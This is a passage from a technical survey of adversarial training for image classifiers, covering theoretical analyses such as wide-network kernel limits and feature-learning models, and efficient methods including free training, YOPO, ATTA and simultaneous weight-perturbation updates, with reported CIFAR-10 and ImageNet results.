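Kumano and colleagues study gradient descent on this bound, which shrinks the weights. They conclude that deep, narrow networks can't be trained adversarially unless they have shortcuts, which are connections that skip layers. They also find that early in training, a measure of capacity changes like $L - tL^2/N$, where $L$ is the depth, $N$ is the width and $t$ is the training time. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the initial capacity but quadruples the rate of decline. The bound depends on the weights but contains no perturbation, so these results describe how the weights shrink but not the feedback between weights and attack.

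### Very wide networks

If the weights stay close to their initial values $\theta_0$, a network's output is approximately linear in them:

$$f(\theta, x) \approx f(\theta_0, x) + \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x)\cdot(\theta - \theta_0).$$

In a very wide network with suitable scaling, each weight has to move only slightly to fit the training data, so the approximation can hold throughout training. The output can still be highly nonlinear in the input. A gradient step on an example $x'$ changes the output at another input $x$ in proportion to the neural tangent kernel,

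$$\mathcal K(x, x') = \nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x)\cdot\nabla_\theta f(\theta_0, x').$$

In ordinary training, the kernel's values at the training inputs form a constant matrix. Adversarial training keeps moving these inputs, so the matrix changes even when the kernel function doesn't.

Gao and colleagues (2019) and Zhang and colleagues (2020) proved that adversarial training can still reach a small robust training loss in this regime. Near-linearity makes the loss almost convex in the weights for any fixed perturbed inputs. As in the convex case of Danskin's theorem, a small step therefore moves the weights towards a nearby robust solution, if one exists. This holds for any perturbation the attack returns, as long as the current weights have a higher loss on it than the solution does.

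The two results require different networks. Gao and colleagues assume a smooth activation function and a width exponential in the number of inputs, which is impractical even for small images. Zhang and colleagues allow ReLUs and need only polynomial width. Mianjy and Arora, in *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, point out that neither group analyses how the attack finds its perturbations. They describe the guarantees as covering the attack used in training, but also say that the proofs assume access to optimal attacks. These descriptions are consistent if we treat the attack as a given function. A low loss against that function implies robustness only if it returns nearly the worst perturbations.

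### Errors in closed form

Fu and Wang (2023), in *Theoretical Analysis of Robust Overfitting for Wide DNNs*, include the attack's steps in their analysis. A hard limit on perturbation size is awkward in continuous time, so they drop it and run the attack as gradient ascent on the loss for a fixed time $S$. A learning rate $a_i(t)$ sets the attack's strength on example $i$ at training time $t$.

Take a network with one output and the loss $\frac12(f-y)^2$. Fu and Wang freeze the network's input gradient at its initial value on the unperturbed example. With $\kappa_i = \|\nabla_x f(\theta_0, x_i)\|^2$, the output during the attack follows

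$$\frac{df}{d\tau} = a_i\kappa_i (f - y_i),$$

so the attack multiplies the error by $g_i = e^{a_i\kappa_i S}$. The weights then respond to this enlarged error. Let $r$ be the vector of errors on the unperturbed training examples, $\mathcal K$ the kernel matrix for these examples and $G$ the diagonal matrix of the factors $g_i$. Then

$$\frac{dr}{dt} = -\mathcal K\,G(t)\,r, \qquad r(t) = e^{-\mathcal K\,\Xi(t)}\,r(0), \qquad \Xi(t) = \int_0^t G(\tau)\,d\tau.$$

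With $k(x)$ for the kernel values between a new input $x$ and the training inputs, the prediction is

$$f_t(x) = f_0(x) - k(x)^\top \mathcal K^{-1}\left(I - e^{-\mathcal K\,\Xi(t)}\right) r(0).$$

Ordinary training gives the same formula with $\Xi(t) = tI$. (The exponential is exact if the factors keep the same proportions between examples, for instance if each is constant. Otherwise the matrices at different times need not commute.)

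These equations use the weight gradient at the unperturbed input, so the attack changes how fast the network learns from each example but not what it learns from it. Using this gradient is reasonable in Fu and Wang's limit, where the input dimension $d$ goes to infinity along with the widths. In that limit, the attack moves an input a bounded distance, which becomes negligible relative to the input's length but still changes the output. A maximum-norm constraint behaves differently because it allows a Euclidean distance of $\varepsilon\sqrt d$, which grows with the input dimension.

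### Why long training undoes the effect

Suppose there are two training examples with labels $+1$ and $-1$, the kernel matrix is the identity, and all outputs start at zero. A new input has kernel values 0.6 and 0.5 with the two examples. The attack leaves the first error unchanged and multiplies the second by 4.

| Training time | Prediction, ordinary training | Prediction, adversarial training |
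|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.039 | −0.196 |
| 1 | 0.063 | −0.112 |
| 2 | 0.086 | 0.019 |
| 5 | 0.099 | 0.096 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.100 |

Adversarial training fits the second example first, so the new input initially gets a different label. Once it has fitted both examples, the difference disappears. Fu and Wang call this degeneration and propose it as the main cause of robust overfitting. In their account, early stopping helps because it preserves the differences in $\Xi(t)$.

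The proof of the limit covers only small enough perturbations, but in the linearised model the result holds at any strength. The quantity $r^\top\mathcal K^{-1}r$ falls at rate $2r^\top G r$, and every factor in $G$ is at least 1, so all the errors shrink to zero. The weights move only along the weight gradients of the unperturbed examples, and only one point they can reach this way fits every label.

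The simplifications contribute a lot to this outcome. Freezing the input gradient means the network can't become less sensitive to its input as far as the training attack is concerned. The attack also weakens by itself. Once $f = y$ at the unperturbed example, the squared loss has zero gradient there, so the attack doesn't move, even if a perturbation of size $\varepsilon$ would cause a large error. An attack with a fixed limit and a random start would find that error.

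The proof that a wide network follows its linearised version covers only a fixed training time, but degeneration happens as time goes to infinity. The theorem therefore doesn't show what a network of a given width does in the long run. The equations also contain no learning rate for the weights, although lowering that rate triggered the fall in robustness in the experiments of Wang, Li and colleagues. Their network also kept most of its robustness to the end, while an ordinarily trained network has almost none.

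### Training an infinitely wide network

If the robustness comes from the entries of $\Xi$, one can optimise them directly. Fu and Wang do this in Adv-NTK, using 12,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They build the infinite-width predictor from 10,000 of the images and fit the diagonal entries of $\Xi$ by gradient descent on PGD examples of the remaining 2,000. Final robust accuracies at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ include the following.

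| Hidden structure | PGD training, finite width | Infinite width, ordinary | Adv-NTK |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 fully connected layers | 26.93% | 2.81% | 23.45% |
| 5 fully connected layers | 21.05% | 4.74% | 21.90% |
| 10 fully connected layers | 10.00% | 10.04% | 20.21% |
| 3 convolutional layers | 12.62% | 1.31% | 26.79% |
| 10 convolutional layers | 10.00% | 3.50% | 13.13% |

Adv-NTK is far more robust than the ordinary infinite-width predictor in nearly every case, so a suitable $\Xi$ can make the predictor much more robust. This doesn't show that PGD training finds such a $\Xi$ or later loses it. The finite networks that scored 10.00% had failed to train and did no better than guessing among ten classes, so the comparison with them is weak evidence for Adv-NTK. Adv-NTK was also less robust than the best finite networks saved during training. Fu and Wang suspect that finite networks gain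 additional robustness from their nonlinearity.

### Does the kernel stay fixed?

Measurements on finite networks suggest that the kernel does not stay fixed during adversarial training. Loo and colleagues found in 2022, according to Fu and Wang's summary, that the kernel of a finite network rapidly converges to one that encodes robust features. In the fixed-kernel theory, training can only combine the features present at random initialisation. If a network becomes robust by learning better features, the theory omits the process that makes it robust. The kernel could still stay roughly constant after a rapid early change, but the linearisation would then have to start from the changed weights.

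Yunjuan Wang and colleagues (2022) proved that certain two-layer networks whose weights remain close to initialisation are vulnerable to attack. Fu and Wang object that the proof requires inputs of unit length, which real images don't have. The vulnerability result doesn't necessarily contradict the convergence results above, which concern the training examples and may allow different widths and distances from initialisation.

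### A guarantee at any width

Mianjy and Arora don't require the weights to stay near their starting point. Their network has one hidden layer of $m$ leaky ReLUs, which leave positive inputs unchanged and multiply negative ones by a slope $s$ between 0 and 1. Training changes only the hidden layer, and we take the fixed output weights to be $\pm 1/\sqrt m$. The data is linearly separable, meaning that some unit vector $v$ satisfies $y\,v\cdot x \ge \gamma$ for every example $(x, y)$. Each perturbation has Euclidean norm at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon < \gamma$.

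The proof that training progresses holds however the perturbations change within the limit, because every perturbed example satisfies $y\,v\cdot(x+\delta) \ge \gamma - \varepsilon$. If $\gamma = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.4$, for example, this lower bound is 0.6. Let $q_t$ be the probability that the network gives to the wrong label of the perturbed example at update $t$. The update increases the weights' component along a fixed direction built from $v$ by at least $\eta s(\gamma - \varepsilon)q_t$, while the length of the weight vector grows no faster than order $\sqrt{\eta T}$ over $T$ updates. A component can't exceed the length of its vector, so the average of $q_t$ must shrink at least as fast as order $1/\sqrt T$.

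The final step, from a low loss on the perturbations that PGD found to robustness against the worst ones, depends on the attack. For this step, Mianjy and Arora let the attacker maximise $-\ln(1+e^{z})$ instead of the cross-entropy $\ln(1+e^{-z})$, where $z = y f(x+\delta)$. Both functions fall as $z$ rises, so the worst perturbation is the same. But at $z = 5$, a confidently correct answer, cross-entropy has slope −0.007 and the modified loss −0.993, so PGD no longer stalls. The modified loss is also concave in $z$, which allows a convergence proof for PGD as long as the leaky ReLUs are not too nonlinear.

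That last condition weakens the theorem considerably. It bounds the share of examples for which some attack pushes $yf$ to $-\beta$ or below, after scaling the hidden weights to unit length, and requires

$$\beta \ge 2\varepsilon(1-s).$$

But an attack of length $\varepsilon$ can change the scaled output by at most $\varepsilon$. If the slope $s$ is below 1/2, the required $\beta$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so no attack can push a correctly classified example that far. The theorem then covers only examples that the network misclassifies without an attack. A corollary allows arbitrarily small $\beta$ by shrinking the output weights, but this shrinks the largest effect of an attack by the same factor. The guarantee covers some attacks on correctly classified examples when $s$ is above 1/2, and all of them when $s = 1$, where the network is linear. Mianjy and Arora acknowledge that they can't yet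 handle $\beta = 0$ for nonlinear networks, because PGD may need unlimited time to find an attack that barely succeeds.

Weight growth also makes later attacks take more steps, because the step size must shrink as the squared length of the weight vector grows. In the worst case, the total number of attack steps rises like $1/(\gamma-\varepsilon)^4$ as the size limit $\varepsilon$ approaches the margin $\gamma$.

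Their experiments with MNIST digits 0 and 1 show how much the search can affect the measured error. An ordinarily trained network with 100 hidden units had a test error of 0.3% under a Euclidean PGD attack on cross-entropy, and 25.6% under the same attack on the modified loss. The two errors were the same for FGSM, because changing the objective doesn't change the gradient's sign. On CIFAR-10, the change made almost no difference to training. With 16 attack steps at $\varepsilon = 8/255$, robust accuracy was 48.9% with cross-entropy and 48.8% with the modified loss.

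### How an attack changes which feature comes next

Li and Li (2024), in *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness*, track the feedback between weights and perturbations more directly. They divide each artificial image into patches. A few patches contain a robust feature of the image's class, which is too strong for the attack to erase. The remaining patches, which are far more numerous, contain a non-robust feature that is weak enough to erase. All features are orthogonal, and every patch also contains noise.

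The network is a two-layer convolutional network. Each filter responds to every patch separately, and the score for a class is the sum of its filters' responses. Apart from noise, a filter for class $i$ has the form $A u_i + B v_i$, where $u_i$ is the robust feature and $v_i$ the non-robust one. The proof tracks how $A$ and $B$ change during training. The activation function is a smoothed ReLU that is proportional to the cube of its input near zero.

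In one of their simulations, each image has one robust patch of strength 2 and fifteen non-robust patches of strength 1. For a single filter with response $z^3/3$, and leaving out noise and constant factors, ordinary training gives

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 8A^2, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = 15B^2.$$

The 8 is the cube of the robust strength, and the 15 is the number of weak patches. If $A$ and $B$ start equal, $A$ has only about doubled by the time $B$ becomes large. By then the network classifies the training images well and the loss gradient shrinks, so the network learns little of the robust feature.

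Adversarial training adds an attack at every update. It takes one gradient step that lowers the correct class's score and clips the result to $\varepsilon = 1.2$. The input gradient on a non-robust patch is $B^3$. With the simulation's attack learning rate of 1,000, the attack removes a share $1000B^3$ of the feature, up to all of it. On the robust patch, the same calculation gives a share of $2000A^3$, but clipping caps it at $1.2/2 = 60\%$. Growth depends on the cube of the strength that remains:

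$$\frac{dA}{dt} = 8A^2\left(1 - \min(0.6,\, 2000A^3)\right)^3, \qquad \frac{dB}{dt} = 15B^2\left(1 - \min(1,\, 1000B^3)\right)^3.$$

Starting both coefficients at 0.02 gives the following.

| Time | $B$ (non-robust) | Share the attack removes | $A$ (robust) | Share the attack removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.020 | 1% | 0.020 | 2% |
| 2.2 | 0.050 | 13% | 0.030 | 5% |
| 5.6 | 0.090 | 73% | 0.056 | 35% |
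| 17.8 | 0.097 | 90% | 0.100 | 60% |
| 27.6 | 0.097 | 93% | 0.200 | 60% |

The attack is weak at first because small coefficients give small input gradients. During this stage, the network mainly learns the non-robust feature. As the network learns this feature, it becomes more sensitive to it, and the attack removes more of it from the training images. By time 5.6, little of it is left to learn from, and $B$ stalls just below 0.1. The robust feature always keeps at least 40% of its strength, so $A$ continues to grow and overtakes $B$.

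Li and Li prove a version of this for many filters, several classes and noisy patches. After ordinary training, the network has high accuracy on unperturbed test data but almost none under attack. Adversarial training gives it high accuracy on new data under every allowed perturbation, even though the training attack takes only one step. In their simulation, the network began to gain robust accuracy at about epoch 150. Until then it had none, although it classified unperturbed test data perfectly.

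The true features of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographed house numbers) are unknown, so Li and Li reconstructed images from the internal representations of trained networks. They used images from an ordinarily trained network as non-robust data and images from an adversarially trained one as robust data. Adversarial training improved accuracy on the robust data and limited it on the non-robust data. This agrees with the theory, but the test is somewhat circular, because an adversarially trained network is likely to recognise features taken from another one.

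The model also excludes both failures discussed earlier, the collapse of one-step training and the late fall in robustness on new data. Real features probably overlap within a patch as well, so an attack on one would alter others.

### Distillation and memorised noise

*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (Lee and Chung, 2026) changes the data model so that robustness can fall. In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on perturbed inputs to match the output probabilities of a robust teacher. Each artificial image has one patch with a robust feature, and the rest is noise. A few images contain a second robust feature that the student can't represent, because the proof keeps the student's weights orthogonal to that feature.

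The student first learns the feature it can represent, and the gradients from images with that feature fade. The loss stays high on the other, unlearnable images because the student can't represent the feature that distinguishes them. Their gradients persist and push the weights towards the particular noise in those images. An attacker can later exploit these memorised noise directions on new images. Lee and Chung prove that the robust test error tends to zero without unlearnable images, but to at least 1/2 with even a few of them.

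The same happens in distillation if the teacher is confident on the unlearnable images. If the teacher gives both labels equal probability on those images, the student is not persistently pushed to memorise them, and it stays robust past the time when it would otherwise have done so.

The proof assumes that the training attack finds the exact maximum, but this attack can change only the strength of the feature patch, while the test attacker can change every patch. Because the training attack leaves the noise patches unchanged, failure in this idealised setting need not come from the teacher's supervision, although Lee and Chung argue that it must. An attack on the noise patches might suppress memorised noise, as Li and Li's attack suppresses non-robust features.

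The experiments on CIFAR-10 independently support the idea. Lee and Chung trained 60 models of an 18-layer residual network with different methods and seeds, and tested each at its most robust epoch. All 60 misclassified the same 5,217 training images under attack. For a larger network the number was 1,559. Replacing learnable images with unlearnable ones, up to 20% of the training set, made robust overfitting worse under PGD training. This result is hard to reconcile with Yu and colleagues' finding that robustness still fell after they removed large-loss examples, although they began removing them only around epoch 100.

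Lee and Chung also compared two teachers across five distillation methods. With the teacher that was confident on the unlearnable images, robust accuracy fell by an average of 7.2 points from its best value to the end of training, compared with 0.5 points with the uncertain teacher. The two teachers differ in more than their confidence, but across many publicly available teachers, students also tended to do better when the teacher was less certain on these images.

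### Which proofs follow the attack?

The results differ in how they treat the attack as well as in what they assume about the data and the network.

| Work | Data | Network | Attack in the proof | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deng and colleagues | One input at a time | Two layers, random weights | PGD, step by step | Attack reaches a local maximum |
| Kumano and colleagues | Any | Deep, random, wide | Replaced by an upper bound | Weights shrink; shortcuts help |
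| Gao and colleagues; Zhang and colleagues | Finite training set | Very wide | Taken as given | Small robust training loss |
| Fu and Wang | Finite training set | Width tending to infinity | Continuous ascent, frozen input gradient | Long training ends like ordinary training |
| Mianjy and Arora | Linearly separable | Two layers, any width | PGD on a modified loss, step by step | Few strongly effective attacks |
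| Li and Li | Robust and non-robust patches | Two-layer convolutional | One clipped gradient step | Robust features win |
| Lee and Chung | Feature patch and noise | Two layers, blind to one feature | Solved exactly on the feature patch | Unlearnable images cause memorised noise |

Four of these analyses follow the attack's steps, but only Li and Li show the perturbations changing which feature the network learns next, and they do so for a single-step attack. Deng and colleagues hold the weights fixed. In Fu and Wang's equations, the attack changes only how fast the network fits each example. Mianjy and Arora's bound on training progress holds for any perturbation within the limit.

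## What changes when perturbations are kept and updated alongside the weights?

PGD training uses most of its computation to find perturbations, then discards them after a single weight update. In 2019, several groups tried to save some of this computation by reusing perturbations or parts of the gradient computation. When a perturbation is kept after a weight update, the network trains on a perturbation that is partly out of date.

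### Two coupled updates

For one example, the simplest procedure of this kind updates the pair $(\theta, \delta)$ as follows:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_t, x+\delta_t, y), \qquad \delta_{t+1} = \Pi\left[\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x \ell(\theta_t, x+\delta_t, y))\right].$$

As in PGD, $\Pi$ enforces the size limit. The attack step uses the weights $\theta_t$, but the network has weights $\theta_{t+1}$ when it next receives the new perturbation. By then, the input gradient has changed by about $-\eta\, C\,\nabla_\theta\ell$, where $C$ again contains the mixed second derivatives. The latest attack step is wrong only at pixels where this change flips the gradient's sign, which should be rare when the learning rate is small. Earlier steps stored in $\delta_t$ used even older weights.

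The two-weight logistic example from the first section shows the delay. There, the third weight update made the second weight positive, so the worst perturbation of the second input jumped from $+0.1$ to $-0.1$. Suppose we instead keep the perturbation and move it by $\alpha = \varepsilon = 0.1$ at each update.

| Weight update | Second entry of $\delta$, fresh attack | Second weight afterwards | Second entry of $\delta$, kept | Second weight afterwards |
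|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −0.1 | 0.114 | +0.1 | 0.193 |
| 5 | −0.1 | 0.191 | 0 | 0.305 |
| 6 | −0.1 | 0.265 | −0.1 | 0.378 |

The fourth update uses the old perturbation because the attack has not yet taken a step using the new sign. The fifth uses a half-corrected one because a step of $\varepsilon$ moves an entry only from the edge of its range to the middle.

This delay can enlarge a cycle. In the product game $w\delta$ with $\eta\varepsilon = 0.1$, a fresh best response made the weight alternate between $0.05$ and $-0.05$. With a kept perturbation that starts at $\varepsilon$ and moves in steps of $\varepsilon$, the weight swings between $0.15$ and $-0.15$ and repeats its cycle every eight updates. The limit on the perturbation's size prevents the outward spiral that occurs with unconstrained simultaneous updates, and a smaller learning rate still shrinks the swing.

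### "Free" adversarial training

Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, used these coupled updates to cut the cost of training. As in SORA, the backward pass for the weights also supplies the input gradient. Their algorithm, Free-$m$, uses each batch $m$ times in a row:

1. Take a new batch and add the perturbations left over from the previous batch.
2. Run the network forward and backward once to get both gradients.
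3. Take a gradient step in the weights, move every entry of the perturbation by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the loss, and clip it to the limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the batch has produced $m$ weight updates.

Shafahi and colleagues divide the number of passes through the data by $m$, so their method makes as many weight updates as ordinary training and takes roughly the same amount of computation.

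The first update on each new batch trains on leftover perturbations that were computed for different images and older weights. This affects half of all updates at $m = 2$ but only an eighth at $m = 8$, which may partly explain why $m = 2$ gave much less robustness. The table shows results for a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with $\varepsilon = 8/255$.

| Training method | Unperturbed images | Against 20-step PGD | Minutes |
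|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.01% | 0.00% | 780 |
| Free-2 | 91.45% | 33.92% | 816 |
| Free-8 | 85.96% | 46.82% | 785 |
| Seven-step PGD | 87.25% | 45.84% | 5,418 |

On CIFAR-100, Free-8 was also more robust than seven-step PGD training, with 25.9% robust accuracy compared with 22.8%. On ImageNet at $\varepsilon = 4/255$, Free-4 was less robust than two-step PGD training, with 31.8% accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack compared with 36.3%, but the two-step training took about 3.5 times as long. Free training could produce a moderately robust ImageNet model in about two days on one machine with four graphics processors, whereas earlier efforts had used 53 or 128 processors.

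These times are now outdated. *Fast is better than free* (2020), which revived single-step training, criticised free training for still taking over ten hours on CIFAR-10. Researchers still use free training, though. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, used it to train all its robust models.

### YOPO: most attack steps in the first layer

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *You Only Propagate Once*, saved computation inside the attack. Write $f_0$ for the network's first layer and $\theta_0$ for its weights. By the chain rule, the input gradient is

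$$\nabla_\delta \ell = p \cdot \frac{\partial f_0(x+\delta, \theta_0)}{\partial \delta},$$

where $p$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the first layer's output. Computing $p$ requires a pass through the whole network, but the other factor involves only the first layer. Their algorithm, YOPO-$m$-$n$, makes each $p$ serve for several attack steps:

1. Run the whole network forward and backward at the current perturbation to get $p$.
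2. Take $n$ attack steps with $p$ held fixed, recomputing only the first layer.
3. Repeat both steps $m$ times, and compute the weight gradient at each of the $m$ resulting perturbations.
4. Add up these weight gradients and take one weight update.

Free training carries perturbations past a weight update, but YOPO starts each batch with new ones. In YOPO, $p$ is out of date because it was computed for an earlier perturbation. Zhang and colleagues note that Free-$m$ is essentially YOPO-$m$-1, except that YOPO waits until the end of the batch to update the weights. They chose this because accumulating momentum over several versions of the same batch caused serious overfitting.

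The method is derived from Pontryagin's maximum principle, a condition from control theory that an optimal sequence of decisions must satisfy. The derivation treats the layers as successive moments in time, and the perturbation is then coupled only to the first layer's weights. But this holds only for a given $p$, which depends on the weights of all the later layers. The principle therefore splits the computation into two parts without removing the feedback between weights and perturbations.

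The inner steps may also add less than expected. If the first layer is a plain convolution, with its activation function counted as part of the next layer, its output is linear in the input. With $p$ fixed, every inner step then has the same direction, so $n$ sign steps of length $\alpha$ equal one step of length $n\alpha$, clipped to the limit. A useful control would be PGD with $m$ longer steps and the same summed weight gradients.

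On CIFAR-10 with a 34-layer wide network, Zhang and colleagues reported the following.

| Training method | Unperturbed images | Against 20-step PGD | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-step PGD | 87.30% | 47.04% | 2,713 |
| Free-8 | 86.29% | 47.00% | 667 |
| YOPO-3-5 | 87.27% | 43.04% | 299 |
| YOPO-5-3 | 86.70% | 47.98% | 476 |

YOPO-5-3 was 5.7 times as fast as PGD training, partly because it ran for 40 epochs instead of 105. Each epoch was about 2.2 times as fast. Zhang and colleagues suggest that YOPO needs fewer epochs because it also learns from the intermediate perturbations, though they don't report PGD training for 40 epochs. Shafahi and colleagues later matched YOPO's accuracy with Free-10, which reached 48.03% after they adopted YOPO's network and batch size.

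### Keeping a perturbation for every image

Free training passes perturbations on to unrelated images. *Efficient Adversarial Training with Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) instead stores a perturbation for each image and starts from it when that image comes up again an epoch later, after hundreds of weight updates.

Perturbed images from each of the three preceding epochs kept more than 93% of their effect on the current network, measured by errors and by loss. Perturbed images from networks trained separately with other random seeds transferred less well.

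Attack steps accumulated over training were also roughly as effective, step for step, as steps computed on the current weights, even though most of them used older weights. On CIFAR-10, one step per epoch over ten epochs produced about the same loss as 12 PGD steps on the current network. On MNIST, 40 accumulated steps matched 35 new ones.

The resulting method is called ATTA, for adversarial training with transferable adversarial examples:

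1. Load the image's stored perturbation. Apply the same random crop or flip to it as to the image.
2. Take one or more attack steps from there on the current network, keeping within $\varepsilon$ of the original image.
3. Update the weights on the result.
4. Undo the crop or flip and store the perturbation for the next epoch.
5. Every few epochs, replace all the stored perturbations with small random ones.

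The reset is necessary because the weights change drastically early in training, which soon makes perturbations from that stage useless. Undoing the crop keeps each perturbation lined up with its image. On CIFAR-10, Zheng and colleagues reached robustness comparable to PGD training in about 2 hours instead of 33. On MNIST, ATTA with one step per epoch reached 96.31% in 5 minutes, compared with 65 minutes for PGD training.

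The price is memory, about 154 million stored numbers for CIFAR-10. Free training needs to store perturbations for only one batch.

*Overfitting or Underfitting?* compared several of these methods under the same 30-epoch protocol on CIFAR-10. It also introduced APART, which stores a starting perturbation for each image and updates it by gradient ascent. APART adds further perturbations inside the network and learns their step lengths during training.

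| Training method | 18 layers, against 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch | 34 layers, wide, against 20-step PGD | Seconds per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random-start FGSM | 46.06% | 20 | 46.37% | 122 |
| Free-8 | 47.37% | 62 | 47.68% | 252 |
| Ten-step PGD | 47.43% | 133 | 47.12% | 680 |
| ATTA, ten steps | 49.03% | 140 | 54.33% | 706 |
| APART | 49.30% | 29 | 51.10% | 162 |

Ten-step ATTA and ten-step PGD take the same number of attack steps at each visit, which makes them especially useful to compare. Starting from a stored perturbation raised accuracy under attack by 1.6 points for the smaller network and 7.2 for the larger one. The larger network's accuracy on unperturbed images fell from 86.4% to 83.8%, as expected with a stronger training attack. The gains may be smaller against a harder attack such as AutoAttack, which these tests didn't include.

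The same paper argues that stored perturbations protect single-step training from collapse because updating them strengthens the attack, while weight updates tend to weaken it. Its FGSM+ variant, which updates a stored starting point and the step length by gradient ascent, largely prevented the collapse. But changing the starting point over time also varies the training perturbations, so this test doesn't separate the effect of that variation from the effect of a stronger attack.

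Later work applied the idea to single-step training. *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) tried starting FGSM from the perturbations of the previous batch, from the same image's perturbation in the previous epoch, or from a running combination of the image's gradients over all previous epochs. None of these needs extra gradient computations, but the versions that track each image need extra storage. *Improving Fast Adversarial Training with Prior-Guided Knowledge* (2023) points out that perturbations from the previous batch do not correspond to the current images. The same is true of the perturbations that free training carries over from one batch to the next.

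### Do simultaneous updates help on new data?

Farnia and Ozdaglar argued in *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (2020) that updating both players of a min-max problem together can reduce the gap between training and test performance. Cheng, Fu and Farnia applied this idea to free training in *Stability and Generalization in Free Adversarial Training* (2024). Like Tian's analysis of PGD training, theirs compares two training runs on data sets that differ in one example.

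They assume a loss between 0 and 1 whose gradients change at a rate of at most $\beta$, a Euclidean limit on the perturbation, and a learning rate that shrinks like $c/t$ (or $c/(mt)$ for free training). For $n$ training examples and $T$ weight updates, their bounds on the expected gap are of order

$$\left(\frac{T}{n}\right)^{\lambda/(\lambda+1)} \text{ for exact attacks}, \qquad \frac{1}{n}\,T^{\lambda'/(\lambda'+1)} \text{ for free training},$$

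where $\lambda = \beta c$ and, with $\alpha$ for the length of an attack step,

$$\lambda' = \beta c\left(1 + \frac{\beta c}{m} + \alpha\psi\beta\right)^{m-1}.$$

The constant $\psi$ comes from a further assumption that the norm of the input gradient is always at least $1/\psi$. If $T$ grows in proportion to $n$, the bound for free training shrinks as the data set grows, while the bound for exact attacks doesn't.

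The reason lies in how the proofs treat the perturbations of examples that both runs share. Suppose the two runs' weights are a distance $d_\theta$ apart and their perturbations an average distance $d_\delta$ apart. On a batch without the differing example, one round of free training gives at most

$$\begin{pmatrix} d_\theta \\ d_\delta \end{pmatrix}_{\text{new}} \le \begin{pmatrix} 1+\eta\beta & \eta\beta \\ \alpha\psi\beta & 1+\alpha\psi\beta \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} d_\theta \\ d_\delta \end{pmatrix}.$$

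The off-diagonal entries represent the same feedback between the two runs as in Tian's analysis. Cheng, Fu and Farnia draw new random perturbations for every batch and use the same ones in both runs, so $d_\delta$ resets to zero. The original algorithm carries perturbations over from the previous batch, which the bound doesn't cover. For an exact attack, the proof assumes only that both perturbations lie within the limit, so they can be up to $2\varepsilon$ apart even when the weights are almost identical.

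The advantage therefore comes from a short, smooth attack rather than from updating the weights and perturbations simultaneously. Cheng, Fu and Farnia prove a bound of the same order for single-step training, which computes the perturbation before updating the weights. As in Tian's analysis, the argument also covers several smooth attack steps with the weights held fixed, but not PGD with its sign function. In *Algorithmic Stability Based Generalization Bounds for Adversarial Training*, Tian and Mao (2025) attribute robust overfitting to the sign function.

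The bound is too loose to be very informative about real networks. The shortest input gradients in the experiments had a length of order $10^{-3}$, so $\psi$ is around 1,000. With $\beta = 1$, $m = 4$ and the Euclidean limit used in the experiments, $\lambda'$ is more than ten million times $\lambda$. Unless $c$ is very small, the full bound then roughly equals the number of passes through the data, which was 50 in the run with $m = 4$, even though the loss can't exceed 1.

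In the experiments, free training did have a much smaller gap on CIFAR-10. The table shows accuracy under maximum-norm PGD attacks at the end of training, for an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer network on Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

| Training method | Passes through the data | CIFAR-10, training | CIFAR-10, test | Tiny-ImageNet, training | Tiny-ImageNet, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
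| Ten-step PGD | 200 | 95.1% | 43.7% | 100.0% | 13.9% |
| Random-start FGSM | 200 | 81.4% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 13.5% |
| Free-4 | 50 | 63.7% | 46.3% | 99.8% | 14.5% |
| Free-8 | 25 | 55.6% | 48.2% | 60.2% | 15.7% |
| Free-10 | 20 | 52.7% | 46.9% | 39.5% | 16.8% |

On CIFAR-10, the gap was 44 points smaller with Free-8 than with PGD. Lower training accuracy accounts for 39.5 of these points and higher test accuracy for only 4.5. The Tiny-ImageNet results suggest that simultaneous updates aren't enough to shrink the gap. Free-4 also updates simultaneously, but it fitted the training images almost perfectly and had nearly the same gap as PGD. The gap shrank only with more replays, which also meant fewer passes through the data.

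Fewer passes over the data could reduce overfitting regardless of the attack, much as early stopping does. The PGD networks also trained long past the point where robustness usually peaks, so their final accuracy is a weak baseline. To isolate the effect of simultaneous updates, one could train for 25 passes, replaying each batch eight times as Free-8 does, but run a fresh PGD attack before every weight update.

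Cheng, Fu and Farnia also checked that free training didn't merely hide the gradients that PGD needs. Networks from free training were more robust than PGD-trained ones to Square Attack, a random search that uses no gradients. The researchers then applied simultaneous updates to TRADES, a method that penalises differences between the network's outputs on unperturbed and perturbed images. Over five CIFAR-10 runs with perturbations measured in the maximum norm, the average gap fell from 35.3 to 11.4 points, but test accuracy barely changed, from 50.4% to 49.8%, so the smaller gap brought no gain in robustness on new data.

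### Two clouds of particles

Free training follows one network and one perturbation per example. García Trillos and García Trillos proposed a method in 2023 that follows many of each. Let $\theta_i$ be the weights of network $i$ and $\delta_{jk}$ the $k$-th perturbation of training example $j$. In its basic form, each network descends the loss averaged over all the perturbed examples, and each perturbation ascends the loss averaged over all the networks:

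$$\frac{d\theta_i}{dt} = -\operatorname*{avg}_{j,k}\, \nabla_\theta \ell(\theta_i, x_j + \delta_{jk}, y_j), \qquad \frac{d\delta_{jk}}{dt} = \operatorname*{avg}_{i}\, \nabla_x \ell(\theta_i, x_j + \delta_{jk}, y_j).$$

A projection or a penalty keeps the perturbations small. With very many particles, each cloud behaves like a continuous distribution. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions measures how far mass must move to turn one into the other. Measured by this distance, the equations are steepest descent for the networks and steepest ascent for the perturbed data, hence the name Wasserstein ascent-descent.

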